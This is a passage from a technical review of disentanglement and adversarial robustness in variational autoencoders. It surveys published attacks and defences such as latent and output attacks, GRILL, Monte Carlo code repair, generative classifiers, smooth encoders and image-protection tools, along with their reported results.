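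Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, address the variation between seeds. Their model is a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose code has as many variables as the image has pixel values. Its training objective includes the orthogonality term from the small-noise limit of the ELBO as an explicit penalty. On photographs of celebrities, up to 150 of its latent variables reappeared when they retrained it from another seed, compared with at most 16 for tuned variants of the β-VAE and none for a flow without the penalty. This stability lets a label given to a variable in one run carry over to the next. It does not make the variable a true factor, and Galperin and Köthe call their interpretations tentative.

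Another option is to build in knowledge of a particular kind of data. In *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) do this for speech. Their model, DecVAE, first splits a sound into frequency components, typically three or four. One encoder then maps the original sound and each component to separate blocks of latent variables. The training objective pushes the components' embeddings apart while keeping each close to the embedding of the original sound. A weak Gaussian prior acts on the component blocks. DecVAE has no decoder, so it cannot produce latent traversals.

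The table gives DCI disentanglement for DecVAE and three other models. SimVowels consists of synthetic vowels, TIMIT of read speech, IEMOCAP of emotional speech, and VOC-ALS of speech affected by the motor neurone disease ALS. wav2vec2 is a large audio model pretrained on 960 hours of speech. Its codes were compressed to the same size as DecVAE's.

| Model | SimVowels | TIMIT | IEMOCAP | VOC-ALS |
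|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecVAE (wavelet version) | 0.582 | 0.256 | 0.191 | 0.125 |
| β-VAE | 0.062 | 0.202 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| wav2vec2, compressed | 0.383 | 0.464 | 0.297 | 0.208 |

DecVAE scores higher than the β-VAE on all four datasets, but part of the difference may come from code size. DecVAE's code has 192 variables on SimVowels and 320 on TIMIT, compared with 48 and 64 for the β-VAE, and Ziogas and colleagues found that DCI disentanglement rises with the number of variables even for random codes. On real speech, the compressed wav2vec2 codes score higher than DecVAE's even though wav2vec2 was not designed for disentanglement, but wav2vec2 was trained on far more data.

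DecVAE trains without labels, but its results depend on choosing a decomposition that suits the factors. In SimVowels, the vowel mainly affects the two lower frequency peaks and the speaker mainly affects the third. The latent variables divided the information in the same way. Removing the block for the highest component lowered speaker accuracy by 0.12 and vowel accuracy by only 0.02. Using two components instead of three lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.58 to 0.36. The Gaussian prior mattered less, since the model still disentangled the factors without it.

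To see what happens when this assumption fails, the researchers generated signals from two factors, a time lag and a gain, that affect the whole frequency range. No block specialised in either factor. The factors had a correlation of 0.77 in the training data, but the researchers drew them independently for a separate test set, which produced combinations that were rare in training. Accuracy in predicting the lag fell from 0.91 to 0.64. A model can therefore score reasonably well on familiar combinations even if it has learned to use one factor as a clue to the other.

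Models with higher disentanglement also did not perform better on every speech task. On IEMOCAP, DecVAE recognised emotions less accurately than the β-VAE. On VOC-ALS, Ziogas and colleagues tested models trained only on synthetic vowels. DecVAE had slightly higher disentanglement than FHVAE, a VAE designed for sequences. However, its accuracy in identifying speech sounds from speakers new to the classifier was 0.51 to 0.53, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for FHVAE.

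DecVAE's codes initially seemed to predict the stage of ALS well, with an accuracy of up to 0.86. But each patient had only one stage, and recordings of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could succeed by recognising a patient's voice. When the researchers tested on patients who were not in the training data, no model did better than always guessing the most common stage.

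## Attacks on the encoder and the reconstruction

Researchers have certified only small VAEs. For larger ones, the evidence on claim (b) comes from attacks, in which an optimiser searches for the most harmful perturbation. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable to a perturbation of that size, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a better optimiser might have succeeded.

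### What an attack optimises

In all the studies below, the attacker has access to the trained network but does not change its weights. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the input and uses it to change the input step by step. The loss can be defined on either the code or the reconstruction.

In a targeted latent attack, the attacker picks a target image t and looks for a perturbation d that gives the original image x the same code as t:

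minimise KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|t)) + C‖d‖

The constant C sets the penalty for a large perturbation. If the perturbed image's code matches the target's, the decoder reconstructs the target, even though the perturbed image may still look like the original.

An untargeted latent attack needs no second image. The attacker limits the size of the perturbation and moves the code as far as possible from its starting point:

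maximise D(q(z|x + d), q(z|x)) with ‖d‖ ≤ δ

D measures the difference between two distributions and is often the symmetric KL divergence, the average of the divergences in both directions. The radius δ usually limits the change to any single pixel. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) simplifies the problem with the first-order approximation behind the r-robustness bound, in which the mean shifts by the encoder Jacobian J times the perturbation d. With a Euclidean limit on d, the best perturbation lies along the input direction that J stretches most.

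An output attack aims to change the reconstruction. The targeted form moves the reconstruction closer to a target image, while the untargeted form, called the maximum damage attack, moves it further from the original reconstruction. Camuto et al. and Barrett et al. used maximum damage attacks to estimate their margins.

The divergence between codes is a poor measure for comparing models because it depends on the encoder's noise. If two Gaussians have the same σ and their means differ by Δ, their divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.5 therefore gives a divergence of 12.5 nats when σ is 0.1, but only 0.5 nats when σ is 0.5. For this reason, researchers also compare images using multi-scale structural similarity, which scores how alike two images look at several resolutions, with 1 for identical images. A low similarity between the reconstructions of the clean and attacked inputs means the attack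 worked. Like the r-robustness margin, this score is perfect for a fully collapsed model.

### Early demonstrations

In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) attacked autoencoders trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They tried 100 values of C for each of 25 pairs of original and target images. Latent attacks could turn one digit into another, but moving closer to the target required a roughly proportional change to the input. Output attacks only blurred the picture.

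Classifiers were much easier to attack than autoencoders, partly because their last layer turns scores into probabilities. As a score rises steadily from −2 to 2, the probability rises from 12% to 88%, and the predicted class flips halfway. When Tabacof and colleagues examined the scores instead of the probabilities, they found the same proportional trade-off as in autoencoders.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, gave a reason someone might attack a VAE. Suppose a sender and a receiver save bandwidth by transmitting only the codes for images. An attacker publishes a doctored picture of a kitten, the sender encodes it and transmits the code, and the receiver's decoder produces a request for money.

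Most of their reported attacks targeted the VAE-GAN, a VAE trained alongside a second network that judges whether images look real. On house numbers, about 85 of 100 latent attacks produced a convincing zero, compared with about 5 of 100 output attacks. The two methods worked equally well on MNIST when aimed at the same target image, and output attacks did better on faces. Output attacks took three to four times as long because every step has to run the decoder. Random noise of the same size as the perturbations left the MNIST reconstructions almost unchanged.

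In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) quantified the trade-off. They plotted the distance between reconstruction and target against the distance the input had moved, scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, and measured the area under the curve. A reconstruction that approached the target steadily and reached it when the scaled input distance was 0.5 would give an area of 0.25. Plain VAEs averaged 0.25 under latent attacks and 0.27 under output attacks.

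The most resistant model tested was a version of the recurrent VAE DRAW that builds up its image in 16 steps. It scored 0.95 under latent attacks but 0.47 under output attacks, so testing it with latent attacks alone would have made it look almost immune.

### Variational against deterministic autoencoders

Of the attack studies described here, only the one by Tabacof and colleagues compares VAEs with deterministic autoencoders, as claim (b) requires. They found the VAEs "slightly more resistant" on MNIST and SVHN. The dataset made a bigger difference than the VAEs' noise, as both kinds of autoencoder were much harder to attack on MNIST than on SVHN.

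Even the slight advantage is uncertain, because Tabacof and colleagues judged it by eye from plots of 25 image pairs. They also used different attack losses for the two kinds of model, the KL divergence for VAEs and the Euclidean distance between codes for deterministic autoencoders, so part of the difference may come from the attack.

Sampling the code at test time added little protection. Kos and colleagues ran their main experiments on the mean code, then repeated the test with sampled codes. The results changed little on most examples, and the attack generally still succeeded, as one would expect if the perturbation moves the code by many standard deviations.

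There is also evidence that other kinds of regularisation can replace the noise. In *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019) observed that sampling the code of a Gaussian VAE amounts to adding noise to the input of a deterministic decoder. They removed the noise and used other regularisers to smooth the latent space. Their deterministic autoencoders generated images and molecules comparable to or better than those of VAEs. Kumar and Poole derived a deterministic objective in which a penalty on the decoder Jacobian replaces the noise, and models trained with it produced samples close in quality to those of the noisy model.

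These results concern generated samples. Good samples are evidence of a smooth decoder but not of a stable encoder, and latent attacks act on the encoder. The results still complicate the test of claim (b). If a VAE resisted attacks better than a plain deterministic autoencoder, the cause might be smoothness that a penalty could supply just as well. To find out, researchers would also need to attack a deterministic autoencoder with such a penalty, matched to the VAE in architecture and reconstruction quality. None of the attack studies described here includes one. When Camuto and colleagues added noise to the encoder, they compared VAEs only with other VAEs.

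### Penalising total correlation

In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) took it as given that ordinary VAEs are vulnerable and looked for a defence. They argued that attacks exploit an encoder that turns small changes in the input into large changes in the code, and a decoder that turns small changes in the code into large changes in the image.

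A VAE with almost no encoder noise behaves like a deterministic autoencoder. Unrelated images have neighbouring codes, and the decoder never trains on the gaps between codes. More noise makes the code distributions of different images overlap, which closes the gaps and pushes the network to use similar codes for similar images.

A β-VAE increases the overlap by pulling every encoder distribution towards the prior, which greatly reduces reconstruction quality. The total correlation penalty of the β-TCVAE does not pull them towards a fixed distribution. On celebrity photographs with β = 10, the encoder standard deviations levelled off in the β-VAE but rose further in the β-TCVAE. Image quality also fell less in the β-TCVAE as β increased.

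Willetts and colleagues ran targeted latent attacks on β-TCVAEs trained on dSprites, chairs and faces. The final attack loss rose with β on all three datasets, so the attacker ended farther from the target's code for the same effort. In many cases the loss fell again once β became too large.

To limit the damage to reconstructions, they turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent variables, each depending on the layer above. Adding the penalty to a simple chain of layers did not bring the same benefit. They suspect this was because the decoder received only the bottom layer, so an attacker needed to control only that layer. In their Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives every layer and the penalty applies to the top one.

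They ran 500 attacks of each type on each model and aimed the latent attacks at all layers at once. In one example, the attacker tried to turn a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into one of the editor Anna Wintour. The plain VAE produced something close to Wintour, the β-TCVAE produced neither face clearly, and the Seatbelt-VAE's output still looked like Jackman.

The Seatbelt-VAE's attack loss on chairs and faces was about ten million times higher at the largest β than at β = 1, while the negative log-likelihood of the target image, given the attacked code, only doubled. The likelihood is the better guide to robustness because it concerns the output image, whereas the loss sums divergences between codes, which can grow enormously without a matching change in the output.

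Classifiers that used the codes also lost less accuracy. On house numbers, an attack on a plain VAE lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points, to 15%, while an attack on a Seatbelt-VAE lowered it by 21 points, to 57%. Both penalised models were also better at reconstructing clean images from inputs with random noise.

A model that reconstructs every image badly will also reconstruct the attacker's target badly, so blur can be mistaken for robustness. To check for this in the β-TCVAE, Willetts and colleagues compared the distance from the attacked output to the target with the ordinary reconstruction error on the target. Under latent attacks, the distance grew faster than the reconstruction error as β rose, so blur does not explain all of the gain in robustness. The difference was much less clear under output attacks.

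Willetts and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother and noisier code rather than to disentanglement, which the penalty was designed to encourage. They plotted the mutual information gap of β-TCVAEs trained on faces and chairs against the attack loss and found no simple relationship. On this account, a VAE can be robust even when its individual latent variables do not match the factors and are therefore hard to interpret.

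### Retests on other data

Later experiments were less encouraging. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues attacked β-VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST. Under targeted attacks, the reconstructions resembled the target more than the original input, even as β rose. Raising β did reduce the divergence between the codes of the original and attacked inputs, which on its own looks like greater robustness.

The divergence may be smaller partly because the whole latent space contracted. Between β = 1 and β = 10, the average divergence from the prior fell from 15.1 to 3.9 nats, so the codes for any two images would have been closer together.

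They also attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE that generates realistic faces, using 15 original photographs and three targets. They targeted only the upper layers, which control features such as the direction of the face, the hairstyle and the smile. When they attacked the top two groups of latent variables, the altered inputs had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but the reconstructions had a similarity of 0.65 to the target's reconstruction and 0.25 to the original's, so depth alone evidently does not protect a VAE. The attacked faces differed from real ones on a modified version of the ELBO, so a detector might catch them, but an attacker who knew about the detector could add its score to the attack's loss.

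Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) ran a larger comparison in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, with ten untargeted latent attacks on each of 50 images. For the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, they tried β values of 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust model, which favours the regularised models. The table gives the similarity between the reconstructions of the clean and attacked inputs. The last column shows a plain VAE with their own defence.

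| Data | Largest pixel change | VAE | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | VAE with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

On MNIST at radius 0.2, both kinds of regularisation helped. On Fashion-MNIST, both regularised models did worse than the plain VAE at both radii. The standard errors there are about 0.03, so deficits of 0.05 to 0.07 could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

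These results show that a single-layer VAE with a total correlation penalty is not reliably more robust than one without it. They do not directly contradict the results of Willetts and colleagues, who used other datasets, targeted attacks and different measures, and whose strongest model was hierarchical.

### Repairing the code by Monte Carlo sampling

One defence leaves training unchanged and corrects the code after encoding. An attack on the encoder does not alter the decoder, so the decoder and the prior still give the true posterior density of any code, up to a constant factor. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a shirt so that the encoder outputs the code of a boot. The picture still looks like a shirt, so it is unlikely given the boot code, and that code has a low posterior density. Moving the code to a region of high density should bring back the shirt.

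Kuzina and colleagues do this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method borrowed from physics. It treats −log p(x|z) − log p(z) as the height of a landscape and the code as a ball on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the code that the encoder gives for the attacked image.
2. Give the ball a push in a random direction.
3. Follow its motion over the landscape for a number of short steps (20 in the MNIST experiments).
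4. Accept the new position with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)), where ΔH is the change in total energy that results from taking steps of finite length. Otherwise, return to the old position.

If the energy rises by 0.7, for example, the chance of acceptance is about 50%. The researchers ran 500 repetitions of steps 2 to 4 on MNIST and 1,000 on Fashion-MNIST, then decoded the final code.

They also proved an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distribution of repaired codes and the encoder distribution for the clean image. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound is the sum of three terms: the sampler's distance from convergence, the effect of the perturbation on the true posterior, and √(KL/2), where KL is the encoder's approximation error on the clean image. The perturbation term approaches 0 as perturbations shrink,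 but the result does not give its size at a particular radius, such as 0.2. The encoder term can also make the bound useless, because an approximation error of 2 nats alone raises the bound to 1.

In experiments, the repair worked better than this bound would suggest. It raised the similarity on MNIST at radius 0.2 from 0.36 to 0.76, and on a version of MNIST with coloured digits from 0.19 to 0.90. It also lowered the mean squared error of reconstructions of clean MNIST images from 579 to 478.

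However, the repair reduced a classifier's accuracy on the codes of clean images, from 0.90 to 0.76 on MNIST and from 0.78 to 0.56 on Fashion-MNIST. The paper's abstract states that performance on clean inputs does not decrease, which is true of reconstruction but not of classification. Accuracy may have fallen because the researchers trained the classifier on the encoder's mean codes rather than on codes from the sampler.

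The repair is also slow. On MNIST, 500 rounds raised the processing time per image from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds, and for NVAE on faces, 1,000 rounds raised it from 0.4 to 63 seconds. Small models may need far fewer rounds, since the scores on MNIST and its coloured version rose sharply in the first 100 rounds and did not improve in the next 100.

Kuzina and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker did not know about the repair. They also tried an adaptive attack, which maximised the distance between the repaired codes of the original and altered images. At small perturbation radii, this attack hardly changed the reconstruction. At large radii, it in effect redrew the digit in the input image, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9.

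This result may overstate the repair's strength, because the sampler draws new random numbers at every step of the attack. The code may therefore take a different path each time, which makes a good perturbation hard to find even if one exists. Kuzina and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, a standard optimiser, and left more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work.

### Attacks without enough gradient

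Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that standard attacks have overstated the robustness of autoencoders. They attribute this to small singular values in the weight matrices. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a particular direction. During backpropagation, the attack's gradient passes through the same matrices in reverse, so a singular value of 0.001 makes the part of the gradient along that direction a thousand times smaller. After several such layers, almost no gradient is left to guide the optimiser.

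If the gradient along a direction is small, a tiny step in that direction changes the output very little. But the network is nonlinear, so a larger change to the input may have a much greater effect. Without a usable gradient near its starting point, the optimiser does not find that larger change, so the attack stalls and the model looks robust.

Their attack, GRILL, also uses the intermediate layers. Let δ* be the change in the output and δₖ the change in the activations after layer k. In a network with n layers, GRILL maximises

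δ* × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁)

By the product rule, the gradient of GRILL's objective, δ* Σₖ δₖ, is (Σₖ δₖ)∇δ* + δ* Σₖ ∇δₖ. Suppose that, along one input direction, δ* is 3 and its gradient is only 0.001, while the δₖ sum to 5 and their gradients to 0.4. The gradient is then 0.001 for an output attack and 5 × 0.001 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.205 for GRILL. Maximising the sum of the δₖ without the factor δ* produced weaker attacks.

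Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested universal perturbations, in which a single pattern is meant to damage the reconstructions of all images. They measured the Euclidean change in the output over 2,000 images. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest standard attack on the same model. In the last column, each model used the Monte Carlo repair of Kuzina and colleagues, and both attacks took it into account.

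| Model | Added distortion without repair | Added distortion with repair |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE (autoencoder with a diffusion decoder) | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| β-TCVAE | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | about the same | up to 78% |
| Masked autoencoder (deterministic) | about the same | none |

Without the repair, GRILL's gains are mostly larger on models that have near-zero singular values. NVAE has them in many layers, DiffAE has them in the last layer of its encoder, and the other three models have none that are extremely small. The gain on the β-TCVAE does not fit this pattern, and the researchers take it as a sign that GRILL has other advantages too.

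On NVAE and DiffAE, the gradients of the standard attacks stayed close to zero throughout the optimisation, while GRILL's were larger and more widely spread. GRILL needed no more computation per step than a standard latent attack.

The figures for NVAE and DiffAE may still understate these models' vulnerability. Running their decoders takes a lot of computation, so the researchers limited both GRILL and the standard attacks to the encoder. In Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, adding an output attack halved DRAW's apparent resistance. The tests on NVAE and DiffAE don't show whether the same would happen to them.

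On the β-VAE, GRILL had no advantage over the standard attacks until the researchers added the repair, and then it caused up to 78% more distortion. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues explain that the repair acts on the latent code, which especially weakens the standard attacks, while GRILL can still use gradients from earlier layers. The repair reduced distortion overall, even under GRILL, so it does protect the model, but less than the standard attacks had indicated.

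The masked autoencoder is the only purely deterministic model in the table, but its results cannot settle claim (b) because it differs from the VAEs in other ways. It has a different architecture and was pretrained for general photographs, whereas the researchers tested the VAEs on faces. They also attacked it at different radii. The Seatbelt-VAE, which is hierarchical like NVAE, is not in the table. The evidence for its robustness comes entirely from standard latent and output attacks.

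## VAEs that protect or feed other models

Many VAEs are part of a larger system, such as a classifier or an image generator. An attack succeeds if it changes the system's final output, for example the label assigned to a digit. Measuring accuracy under attack also reveals a fully collapsed VAE, because a classifier that takes its codes as input can only guess.

### Classifying by the best explanation

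An ordinary classifier learns which features separate the classes, and it can be confident about an image that doesn't resemble any class. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class y given an image x is proportional to p(x|y), the probability of the image given the class, times the frequency of the class. If all classes are equally common, the best label is the class under which the image is most probable.

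In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained ten VAEs, one for each digit. They used the encoders only in training, because an attacker can fool an encoder. To classify an image, they tried 8,000 random codes in each VAE, picked the best and improved it with 50 steps of gradient descent. Each VAE's score combines the reconstruction error with the divergence from the prior, and the image is labeled with the digit of the VAE that has the best score.

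This design limits how quickly the decision can change. For example, the correct VAE might produce an image at a Euclidean distance of 4 from the input, while the other nine get no closer than 6. Without the divergence term, a perturbation of length ε can raise the correct VAE's distance to at most 4 + ε and lower the others to no less than 6 − ε, so the label cannot change while ε is below 1. With the divergence term included, the average bound on MNIST was 0.69. The bound is guaranteed only if the search finds the closest image each VAE can produce, because missing that image for a wrong class makes the class look farther away than it is. The smallest perturbations that changed the label in practice had a median length of 2.3.

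The search also makes gradients hard to compute, so attacks that rely on them can fail even when the model isn't robust. Schott and colleagues therefore included attacks that need no gradients, attacks that estimate them numerically, and an attack designed for their model. This last attack moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. The table shows the accuracy under the most effective attack for each image.

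| Model | Clean | Euclidean length up to 1.5 | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary classifier, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| One VAE per digit | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| One VAE per digit, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

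The VAEs did much better than the other models against perturbations of limited length and against changes to a few pixels. They did badly when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.3, a far larger perturbation with a length of up to 8.4. Rounding each pixel to black or white raised their accuracy from 8% to 77%, but it also raised the ordinary classifier's from 0% to 64%, so most of the gain probably comes from the rounding rather than the VAEs. MNIST pixels are already nearly all black or white, so rounding is unlikely to work on photographs.

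The perturbations that fooled the VAEs often produced images that looked like something between two digits, which a person might also misread, while those that fooled the adversarially trained classifier were visible but made little sense to a human viewer.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) uses a single VAE to model images and labels together. For each candidate label, the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, and the classifier draws ten codes from it and scores how well they account for the image and the label. This takes much less computation than trying thousands of codes, but it makes classification depend on the encoder again. In the paper's most robust variant, the latent variables generate both the image and the label.

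On MNIST, this variant had an accuracy of 31% under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with 6% to 9% for the other generative variants. A version of the attack with momentum lowered this variant's accuracy to 5%. On CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and frogs, with changes of up to 0.1, its accuracy was 66% under the original attack and 38% under the version with momentum. Li and colleagues also added detectors, one of which rejects an input if its class probabilities look unusual.

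### Adaptive attacks on generative classifiers

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, including this one. The original results already suggested that the attacks Li and colleagues used were too weak. With changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, an attacker can turn any MNIST image uniformly grey, yet even then their attacks did not reduce the accuracy to zero.

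Tramèr and colleagues first tried random perturbations, and after a few thousand attempts per image the MNIST model's accuracy fell below 50%. This happened because the classifier samples its codes randomly. It mislabelled even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly. With an error rate of 5%, twenty submissions give a 64% chance of at least one wrong label. Noise in the code was therefore a weakness in this classifier, whereas claim (b) treats it as a protection. Drawing more codes reduces the problem but slows each classification.

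To find a more reliable attack, Tramèr and colleagues looked at the four parts of the classifier's score: the reconstruction error, the fit of the decoded label, and the log-probability of the code under the prior and under the encoder distribution. Only the fit of the label differed much between classes, so the decision depended on a network that predicts a label from a code, much as in an ordinary classifier, and hardly at all on whether the image looked like the class. They then used projected gradient descent to attack only this part, averaging over 100 codes instead of ten. Accuracy fell below 5% on both MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3, and CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

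The CIFAR-10 model was also vulnerable because it relied on features from VGG16, a pretrained classifier. Li and colleagues had trained new generative classifiers on these features because some of the plain ones labelled fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its VGG16 features matched those of an image from another class. The generative classifier and the detector then received the features of a normal image, so the attack fooled both every time. On MNIST, their attacks fooled both about 90% of the time, and every time once they fixed the random draws.

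Li and colleagues had checked whether hidden gradients explained their results. On MNIST, accuracy was 79% under an attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs and 30% under one that used the true gradients, so they concluded that hidden gradients were unlikely to be the explanation. The check could not show that a gradient attack with a simpler objective would do far better.

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the ten-VAE model and left open whether their methods would work on it. The model has no encoder at test time and no network that predicts labels from codes, so their two main attacks do not apply directly. The evidence for its robustness is the original evaluation, which was unusually thorough for its time but was done by the model's designers, Schott and colleagues.

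Neither kind of generative classifier has done well on ordinary photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the model with one VAE per class labelled only 54% of clean images correctly. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, gives two reasons. A powerful generator can reproduce images unlike those it was trained on, so a VAE trained on cats may reconstruct a dog well enough for the classifier to label it a cat. Measuring similarity between complex images is also difficult. The thesis reports robust recognition of structured colour images and proposes remedies for both problems on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

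### Cleaning the input

Another defence leaves the classifier unchanged and first passes each input through a generative model. A VAE would encode and decode the image, which should remove the perturbation if the decoder produces only normal-looking images. Schott and colleagues reviewed several defences of this type, built on denoising autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and other models, and noted that later tests had found none of them effective. They pointed out that many adversarial images already look normal, so there is nothing obvious to remove. The classifier is also as fragile as before, so an attacker only has to find an input whose reconstruction fools it.

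Finding such an input is easy if the cleaning step is differentiable, because the attacker can optimise through both stages at once. Tramèr and colleagues did this to a defence that cleaned images with a Fourier-type transform. Their attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an earlier attack on an undefended model, so the cleaning added no measurable protection. A VAE is also differentiable, and its encoder is itself open to latent attacks.

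### Encoders trained to be smooth

Another way to use a VAE is to train it without labels, freeze the encoder and fit a simple classifier to the codes. The classifier then inherits whatever robustness the encoder has. In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) explain that an ordinary VAE provides little robustness because the ELBO is a sum over the training inputs and doesn't constrain the encoder's output for any other input, however close.

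They demonstrate this with a model small enough to write out as a table, in which inputs and codes take a limited number of values. Each row of the encoder's table belongs to one input value. If that value never occurs in the data, its row does not affect the ELBO, so it keeps its random starting values throughout training. The decoder did become smooth, as expected from the noise in the code. A neural encoder shares weights between inputs, so it cannot be quite as erratic, but the objective does not require it to be smooth either.

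The proposed remedy, the smooth encoder, uses projected gradient descent at each training step to search for a nearby input whose code distribution is as far as possible from that of the original. Training then penalises the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one into the other. This penalty changes the encoder's gradient but not the decoder's.

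The search takes a lot of computation, and in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues replace it with a consistency check. They noticed that if an ordinary VAE repeatedly encodes and decodes an image, the image drifts and can end up looking quite different. In their autoencoding VAE, the decoder turns a code z into an image, the encoder turns that image into a new code z′, and training keeps z′ close to z. The target for each latent variable is a Gaussian with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.975, a latent variable of 2 should come back as about 1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The images for this check come from the decoder, so the method needs no attacks during training and can repair an already trained VAE without the original data.

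To test the codes, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's means and used projected gradient descent to attack the encoder and classifier together. The table shows the accuracy of digit recognition on a coloured version of MNIST.

| Encoder | Clean | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1× |
| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4× |
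| Smooth encoder, trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4× |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5× |
| Ordinary VAE, repaired afterwards | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5× |

The ordinary VAE's noise gave the classifier almost no protection. The smooth encoder was the most robust when it had trained on perturbations as large as the attacker's, but one trained at a radius of 0.1 failed almost completely against attacks at 0.2. The autoencoding VAE was not trained for a particular radius, and it lost accuracy more gradually.

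By this measure, both methods protect a classifier far better than the Monte Carlo repair of the code. On coloured MNIST, Kuzina and colleagues found that the repair left digit accuracy at 16% for changes of up to 0.1 and lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 42%.

The autoencoding VAE gave limited protection on celebrity photographs. With changes of up to 0.1, the accuracy of classifiers on its codes fell from 78% to 4% for smiling and from 81% to 7% for lipstick, both of which are common in the dataset. Accuracy stayed at 85% for baldness and 92% for moustaches, but few people in the dataset have either, so a classifier that always predicted "no" would score well and no attack could change its answer. The result for eyeglasses is more encouraging. Accuracy fell from 95% to 69%, compared with 33% under attack for a smooth encoder that took over three times as long to train. Ordinary VAEs scored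 about zero under attack. All these attacks used projected gradient descent, and Cemgil and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. None of the tests resembles the component-by-component attack that broke the generative classifiers.

It is also unclear how much the added robustness reduces image quality. On coloured MNIST, Cemgil and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 1,369 for the ordinary VAE and 1,372 for the autoencoding VAE, which suggests almost no loss. However, Kuzina and colleagues obtained an error of 261 for their ordinary VAE on a dataset built in the same way, and they suspected a mistake in both smooth-encoder papers. Smoothing did not cause the discrepancy, since it appears in the ordinary VAE, but differences in implementation or evaluation could account for some of it. The two groups were working on the problem together when Kuzina and colleagues published. The doubt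 concerns the reconstructions and the quality of generated images, not the accuracies under attack.

### The encoder in image generators

Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion are latent diffusion models. A VAE compresses images into codes, a diffusion model learns to generate codes by removing noise in many small steps, and the VAE's decoder turns the finished code into a picture. To edit an existing picture, the system encodes it, adds some noise to the code, removes the noise guided by a text prompt, and decodes the result. Every picture a user uploads therefore passes through the encoder.

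Tools that protect pictures from unwanted editing or imitation take advantage of this. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, describe how three of them work:

- PhotoGuard's encoder attack is a targeted latent attack, which makes the diffusion model edit the wrong content. PhotoGuard also has a stronger attack on the whole generation process, but that requires gradients through every denoising step and is much more expensive.
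- Mist moves the code and also increases the diffusion model's denoising error, which helps the protection carry over to different kinds of imitation.
- Glaze changes an artwork so that a pretrained encoder extracts features of another style. A model trained on such pictures learns a blend of the two styles.

A related tool, Nightshade, poisons training data. For instance, it alters pictures of cakes so that a model trained on them produces a car when a user asks for a cake.

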